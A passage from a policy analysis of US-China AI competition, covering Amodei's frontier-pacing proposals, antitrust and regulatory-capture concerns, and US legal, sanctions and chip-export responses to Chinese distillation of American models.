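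The Chinese government responded only to the restrictions in Amodei's essay. Its commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Another researcher, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei proposed to hold China back while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation.

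Anthropic argues in its May paper that safety talks go best when the United States has a large lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that would leave it permanently in second place, and wants Washington to use the threat of throttling to get a deal both sides can accept. The threat works only if the United States is willing to withdraw it in return for a deal, and Amodei has not offered to trade away the chip controls.

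In his September essay, Amodei wrote of coordinating with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He was firmer in the November sequel, where he named China in summarizing the same step and wrote that the United States should pursue coordination on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also ruled out stopping AI development, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though in a footnote he welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents.

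In the November essay, Amodei is less strict about how much caution the American lead over China allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises his view as that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three pending bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. He now proposes more specific controls on China and treats China as less of an objection to safety rules at home.

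### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law makes the second step of Amodei's plan difficult. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint limit on how quickly companies improve their products could well count as one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept a defence that treated competition itself as the danger.

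Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right, because the need for a waiver depends on the kind of work. Companies can probably share accident reports or adopt the same tests without much legal risk. Agreeing on how much compute to use or when to release their models would be much riskier.

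On 18 September, subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argue that the executives' public statements of support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

On the public evidence, the case looks weak. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need facts pointing to an actual agreement, and that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. The law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for restrictions, even ones that would reduce competition, and much of what the executives said was such a request. The clearest matching promise, to admit outside evaluators, doesn't limit what anyone can sell. The subscribers would have a better case if they found private messages in which the companies discussed slowing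 down.

Critics also doubt that the companies need a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The main danger of a waiver is that companies discussing the pace of development would have to reveal their training schedules, computing plans and release dates, the same information they would need to run a cartel. Having officials attend and publishing the minutes would reduce that danger. A law that set the limits directly would avoid most of it, because the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves. In November Amodei proposed such a law, with speed limits on AI that improves itself.

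### The charge that these requests protect incumbents

Regulatory capture is economists' term for an industry getting the government to regulate in the industry's interest. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was damaging start-ups. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, a newsletter post (Trent, 2026), alleges that slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat".

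Safety rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is the same regardless of a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 20 per cent for a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million.

A coordinated slowdown could also raise profits directly. In an invented example, a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $150 million a month after running costs. A developer that has to replace it every eight months spends $125 million a month on training and keeps $25 million. If the developer and all its competitors agree to replace their models only once a year, it spends about $83 million a month and keeps about $67 million. The extra profit would disappear if a Chinese developer caught up during the longer wait, so a company planning such a slowdown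 would have a commercial reason to want chip controls as well.

Amodei came close to acknowledging this in September, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies would probably need that condition to agree, though a critic would describe a cartel in the same terms.

The timing of Anthropic's call for a slowdown adds to the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that the company was ahead of its competitors, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. A leading developer gains more than its rivals from a rule that slows everyone down. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

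Anthropic's plan for testing models would give it a less noticed advantage. In June Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a dangerous model's release or reverse it afterwards. Anthropic can quickly withdraw Claude, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Unless lawmakers allowed for this, the rule would be much harder on Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese developers than on companies that sell access to their models.

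Anthropic has good answers to parts of the charge. Amodei's main point in reply to Sacks was that the California law Anthropic supported put its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's own proposal would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. It would exempt small companies building on other people's models, but not a start-up trying to train a frontier model.

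Amodei's November proposal also doesn't fit the usual pattern of regulatory capture. An established company generally wants one weak federal law that overrides state laws and protects it from lawsuits. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that complying with the new law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Amodei also wants independent testers and a government with the power to stop a release, unlike the self-regulation that Karpf objects to.

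The support of Anthropic's competitors proves little about whether the plan is self-interested. Altman and Musk would hardly have endorsed a plan designed only to keep Anthropic ahead. But companies that are behind can gain when the leader pauses, and all of them would gain if it were harder for new competitors to enter the market.

### What the requests cost

One way to test a company's motive is to check whether it bears the burden of what it recommends, so the table includes steps that companies have taken themselves as well as their requests to government.

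| Company | Request or step | Cost to the company | Benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Protection from state laws and copyright claims | None obvious | Lower costs and less legal risk |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Outsiders may find and report failures | Credibility |
| Anthropic | Refusing Chinese-owned customers | Several hundred million dollars, by its own account | Chinese rivals lose a useful tool |
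| Anthropic | Tighter chip controls | Friction with Nvidia, a supplier and investor | Weaker rivals and more chips for others |
| Anthropic | Delaying its next model by six weeks | Part of its lead over American rivals | Better security and reputation |
| Nvidia | Looser chip controls | Political criticism | More sales |

Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies is the best example of a costly choice. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars, a large sum for a company that took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and its American competitors could pick up some of the customers. Amodei also kept criticising chip sales to China after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in January 2026 he compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

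The six-week delay is harder to judge. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called it very substantial, given how close the American companies are to one another. It gives competitors a chance to catch up, and Amodei said no security incident had forced it. But Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect its model weights from theft, which is in its own interest. It also announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when the news could no longer affect how much it raised from the sale. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

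Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. This slows Anthropic only a little, and Amodei presents it as a first step towards a legal speed limit. If that limit became law, Anthropic's competitors would have to wait too.

Mowshowitz, who supports most of Amodei's policies, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and in other cases has little choice. That seems fair. It is hard to find anything on OpenAI's 2025 list, or in Nvidia's argument for exports, that would have hurt either company much. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators is an exception, provided the company gives them the access it described.

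The test has limits, because a sincere sacrifice may also be profitable if it brings in staff and customers. A company can spend money on a good reputation as it would on advertising, and Anthropic sells to businesses and governments that want a supplier they can trust. Amodei says that Anthropic's reputation for responsible behaviour attracts researchers, and that its competitors copy its practices to keep up.

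### Why self-interest doesn't settle the matter

A policy can be sound even when a company asks for it to make money. If chip controls slow Chinese military AI, they do so whether Anthropic wants them to protect democracy or to raise its share price. Nvidia might be right that controls help Huawei, although it would say so even if they didn't. The companies' motives don't show which of them is right, because both stand to gain from the policies they want.

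Some people with much less at stake agree with part of Anthropic's request. Chan, the Brookings specialist, also wants the United States to prevent distillation campaigns, but doesn't think they fully explain Chinese progress, a view that weakens part of Anthropic's reasoning.

Knowing a company's interests is most useful for deciding what to check. Claims that rest on records only the company holds, such as the number of exchanges in a distillation campaign, deserve more caution than claims anyone can test. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about how quickly Huawei's output will grow, which outsiders can observe. If it stays at a few per cent of Nvidia's, as Anthropic expects, the case for controls gets stronger, while rapid growth would strengthen Huang's argument.

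A company's interests also help predict what it will leave out. In its May paper, Anthropic treated cheap Chinese models as a threat and didn't weigh what American customers save by using them. Nvidia says little about Chinese developers using the chips it sells to China to compete with its American customers. When OpenAI asked for freedom to train on copyrighted work, it stressed the race with China and said much less about what writers and publishers would lose.

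It would cost Anthropic less to publish the results of its own distillation experiments than to delay a model. The results would help Congress decide how much protection is worth paying for, and they might show that Anthropic needs less than it has asked for.

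## What governments have done and what it can achieve

By early December 2026, the US government had repeatedly accused Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation but had not penalised any of them for it. It has gone further on chips, and since 19 November has required companies to have a licence to supply advanced American chips to any data centre in the world that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

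### Warnings, a bill and threats of sanctions

The White House science office set out the administration's position on 23 April in a memo signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the office promises to develop best practices with American companies and tell them what the government learns about distillers. It also promises to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memo names no penalty. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

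The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced on 15 April, is more specific. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to none, IAPS reports. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to identify the foreign companies that distill closed American models and the resellers that help them. The department would publish their names, and a committee of officials would then vote on adding them to the department's Entity List of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply with controlled technology. The bill would also let the president freeze their assets.

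The assessment would have to cover how much distillation contributes to each Chinese company's models. Just Security considers this particularly important, because the public record doesn't show it. If the bill became law in December 2026, the assessment would not be due until around June 2027.

The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but calls its definition of the offence too broad, because the definition relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so a developer could widen the range of conduct that leads to federal sanctions by changing its own terms.

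The bill was still not law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a milder proposal from October for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidance on defending against distillation.

The administration could have acted without Congress. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for companies whose covert distillation amounted to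 theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that no sanctions or designations had followed by mid-October.

In November the Commerce Department added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore to its export blacklist, along with six companies tied to the data-centre operator Megaspeed. The reason was suspected diversion of chips to China, not distillation, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

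### What existing law reaches

Breach of contract looks like the simplest claim, since distillers break the terms they accept when they open an account, but the developer must prove that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. The account holder may be a reseller or an invented person, and a company that buys transcripts from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have agreed to any terms covering them. The loss is also hard to prove, because the developer was often paid for its answers. It would have to show how much business it lost because those answers improved a competitor's model.

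The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, fits some of the conduct better. The developer or prosecutor must show that someone intentionally entered a computer system without authorisation, or entered parts of it that were off limits to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't exceed their authorised access merely by using it for an improper purpose. Sokhansanj concludes that breaking the terms of service generally doesn't violate the Act, but that returning under a false identity after a ban could. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who used other people's credentials to get into a public website. Anthropic describes similar conduct when it says resellers use stolen access keys.

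Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner must also show that the defendant obtained it by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. The secrecy requirement is the problem, because anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. Sokhansanj points to *Compulife v. Newman*, a case about insurance quotes, as the outer limit of this protection. The court allowed a claim over mass copying from a public website, but the copied quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved software code.

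Sokhansanj accepts that the analysis would change if distillers obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, which Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot did. A developer that encrypts its model's reasoning has clearly tried to keep it secret, and tricking the model into printing it looks more like improper means than asking an ordinary question. If Anthropic can prove its allegation, it has a much stronger trade-secret claim over that reasoning than over the many millions of ordinary answers.

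Copyright gives AI developers little protection for their models' outputs. American law requires a human author, so a model's answers generally have no copyright unless a person contributed enough to them. The developers' terms usually give any rights that exist to the customer. Sokhansanj argues against creating a new right in outputs because it would let AI companies control how people use text that the companies didn't write. Such a right would also fit poorly with the companies' claim that they may train on other people's books.

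Even a developer with a good case would struggle to pursue it against a Chinese company. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, Chinese courts rarely enforce American civil judgments, and the training records are on the defendant's servers. Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and business abroad, has something to lose in an American court, while DeepSeek has very little. American courts can also reach resellers that use American banks or servers.

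Sanctions avoid most of these difficulties because the government doesn't have to win a trial first. Officials can add a company to the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 is stricter. As IAPS explains, the president must find that a foreign person knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, and that the theft seriously threatens national security or economic stability. The president must then impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions. The government first used the act on 24 February 2026, but not against any of the companies accused of distillation. Using it against them would again raise the question of whether a model's answers can be trade secrets.

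### Chips and rented computing

The United States loosened its controls on direct chip sales to China in January 2026. It now reviews licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X to Chinese commercial buyers case by case, instead of refusing them by default, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits.

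Chinese companies could still use Blackwell chips by renting them abroad. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to stop China from "simply renting what they can't buy", in Gottheimer's words (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). The bill's main provision would only let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the government.

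The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, went much further in November with a new rule. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to keep companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is American. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

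The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which score the same, so its cluster would have been about 2.7 times the limit. Data centres count together if they are linked to work as one.

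A cluster just under the limit would be far too small to pretrain a competitive frontier model in a reasonable time, but it could easily handle distillation. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February might have collected 80 billion tokens of answers, on the high estimate used earlier. Training a model of V3's size on all of them once would take 760 H100s less than a day, assuming the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Chip controls do limit the pretraining before distillation and the reinforcement learning after it, but they hardly limit distillation itself, although Anthropic argues that they do.

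The rule has other weak points. It depends on what the supplier knows, so it gives Chinese customers a reason to use shell companies to hide their identity. An operator could also split customers among sites that aren't linked, which would work for answering users' requests but be much less useful for training one large model.

Congress is close to adding its own restrictions. In July its members moved to put three export-control bills into the annual defence bill, and Beijing condemned the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last senator whose approval they needed agreed on 3 December (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The most important of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. That would turn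 present policy into law, so a president couldn't trade it away in negotiations during that time.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, says Congress was on track to pass it within days. The three acts named in that title all concern chips and the machines that make them. The distillation bill is not among them, although Just Security thought in the spring that it might also be added to the defence bill.

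### What it costs to control a model itself

The United States also tried to control access to a model in June 2026, when a temporary export-control order suspended Claude Fable 5.

Export controls on a chip affect a few large buyers, and the seller can usually ship them something else. A model offered through an API has many customers, some of whom hide their location. If the government forbids foreign access, the developer has to verify every customer or cut them all off. Cutting them all off is quicker, but honest customers lose the product too.

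Anthropic earned an average of about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or some $2.4 billion over the 19 days of the suspension. If Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that, and half its customers used an older Claude model instead, Anthropic would have lost about $120 million. Those shares are invented, and they leave out what may be the larger loss, from businesses that hesitate to build on a model that can disappear three days after its release. Customers outside the United States have the most reason to hesitate, and they can download Chinese weights instead.

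The order probably did little against distillation, because most of the campaigns that Anthropic has described drew on its Opus models instead.

Controlling model weights would burden developers much less, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't want to hand over their best weights anyway. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing this control. The November 2026 rule on rented computing tightened control over who may rent the chips, but it also formally removed the government's only specific export control on frontier model weights.

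### China's countermeasures and its own fear of leakage

In the September statement that Chen and Li reported, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but did not specify them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little or nothing in China, so Beijing can't hurt them much by closing its market. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals the more serious threat. China has imposed them before, and the United States has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets.

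This threat has probably influenced American policy already. As part of a trade truce, the administration suspended a rule that automatically extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one. The suspension lasts until November 2026. The administration also held back from listing DeepSeek for similar reasons. Retaliation would hurt companies such as carmakers and defence manufacturers, most of which would not gain from less distillation.

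China is also worried about losing technology. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. According to ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

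The draft does not restrict access to a model's answers, the route that American developers complain about most. Chinese developers have less to lose from such access, since most publish their weights and many permit distillation. The controls would matter more if those companies began to keep their best models private, as Anthropic says some are doing. American developers and customers would then lose some of what they now get from China for free.

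### The proposed remedies compared

Three of the main proposals, from IAPS, Just Security and Sokhansanj (who writes for the legal research group LawAI), call for developers to share information about distillers and accept that companies also use distillation legitimately. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, takes a similar view and wants Washington to sanction "industrial-scale fraud", not the technique. The four proposals disagree mainly about how much punishment the evidence justifies.

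| Remedy | Route it narrows | Who pays | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing data on suspicious accounts | Distillation by customers who move between providers | Developers, and customers who lose some privacy | Lawyers block it, or resellers use providers that don't take part |
| Stricter customer checks | Fraudulent accounts | Honest customers, especially small and foreign ones | Distillers steal identities or buy transcripts |
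| Entity List | Exports of chips and other technology to the listed company | American suppliers | Subsidiaries, smuggling and rented chips |
| Freezing assets and banning transactions | Payments, resellers and foreign cloud providers | American users of Chinese models, and industries hit by retaliation | The president doesn't use it, or China retaliates |
| Public money for American open models | None directly, though it reduces demand for Chinese models | Taxpayers | The models fall behind, or Chinese developers build on them |

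Information sharing is the least burdensome remedy and the easiest to defend. Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting what they exchanged. Telling a competitor which accounts look fraudulent would probably be lawful. In 2014 the antitrust agencies issued a statement to reassure companies that shared information about cyberattacks, and Congress added a legal safe harbour in 2015. Just Security proposes the same two steps for distillation, and Sokhansanj also favours a safe harbour.

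Customer checks make it more expensive to run thousands of false accounts, but only at the providers that do them, and distillers can go through cloud platforms and resellers that check less. IAPS therefore wants NIST to write a defence framework covering access controls, monitoring and response, mainly for smaller providers that lack the expertise to do it alone. Resellers that profit from distillers will ignore a voluntary framework, while a compulsory one will force small American companies to spend a much larger share of their budgets on compliance than Google does.

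Just Security has the most detailed plan for penalties. The first stage would add the developers to the Entity List. The second would bar American cloud companies from selling them training compute and freeze the assets of individual executives and resellers. Full sanctions on the developers would follow only if they carried on. At each stage, the US government would state what a company had to do to get the penalties lifted. The November rule already covers part of the second stage, and applies to foreign data centres as well as American ones.

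The United States tried something like the plan's first stage when it put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 because of the company's links to the Chinese military. Anthropic says Zhipu was still distilling Claude in the summer of 2026. Zhipu has also kept releasing strong models, and many American businesses use them, since the list restricts what Americans may send to a company, not what they download from it. The listing may have slowed Zhipu's work, but it didn't stop it.

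Full sanctions would do more damage and harm more people. Just Security acknowledges that they would raise hard questions for American companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models. A start-up like Lindy, which now runs on DeepSeek, might have to rebuild its product. It would also be harder to persuade other governments to join, because their companies use the same models.

IAPS would go further than Just Security in one respect: it would have Congress declare that distillers on the government's list had taken part in trade-secret theft. That would settle the question that makes the 2022 act hard to use. Sokhansanj warns that such a definition could spread into private lawsuits, where large developers could use it against smaller American competitors. That risk seems serious because many American developers train on other models' outputs. Fedasiuk's focus on fraud avoids that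 risk and gives prosecutors something easier to prove, since a false name or a stolen card is itself evidence. It would not cover a distiller who used an honest account, and Fedasiuk expects that stopping the attacks would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

American businesses use Chinese models because they are cheap and adaptable. Public support for open models could give these businesses a good American alternative, whatever happens with distillation. Zhou counts efforts to strengthen American open-weight models among Washington's emerging responses. But anyone, including the Chinese army, can download such a model. Taxpayers would also have to keep paying for new versions, because an open model loses most of its appeal when a better one comes out a few months later.

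Sokhansanj's least expensive suggestion is to have the government's testing centre, CAISI, find out how much distillation improves dangerous capabilities and whether open-weight models already provide the same help. H.R. 8283 would have the Commerce Department do something similar. CAISI is part of that department and could begin before the bill passes.

### What the measures have changed so far

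As far as the public figures show, the warnings of April 2026 didn't deter anyone. The Alibaba campaign that Anthropic reported in June began on the day the House committee voted, and Anthropic's counts for the following months were far higher than those it had published in February, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Moonshot's K3, released in July, was also slightly closer to the American frontier than the company's previous model had been in April.

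The first sign of a slowdown came in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says Z.ai (Zhipu) had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. One source attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model about a quarter of the size.

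If the source is right, American companies' own defences have had more effect on distillation than anything the government has done. When Axios asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in July whether distillation was a technical or a policy problem, he said it was "definitely a technical issue". But the evidence here is one person's explanation for one late model, and developers of very large models miss deadlines for many reasons.

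Most claims about the chip rule's effects are still forecasts. Z.ai may have to postpone GLM-5.5 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes pressure on chips and on access to American models as arriving together. Chinese companies have a reason to tell reporters that the rule will hurt if they hope to get it softened while the government is taking comments on it.

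The cost of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and 24 November, to $7.19 an hour, and data centres in Asia have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. If that continues, some of the computing power that Chinese developers give up will go to American developers, several of which are short of it. The rule would then widen the gap by giving American developers more computing power as well as leaving Chinese developers with less, though no measurement yet shows that the gap has widened because of it.
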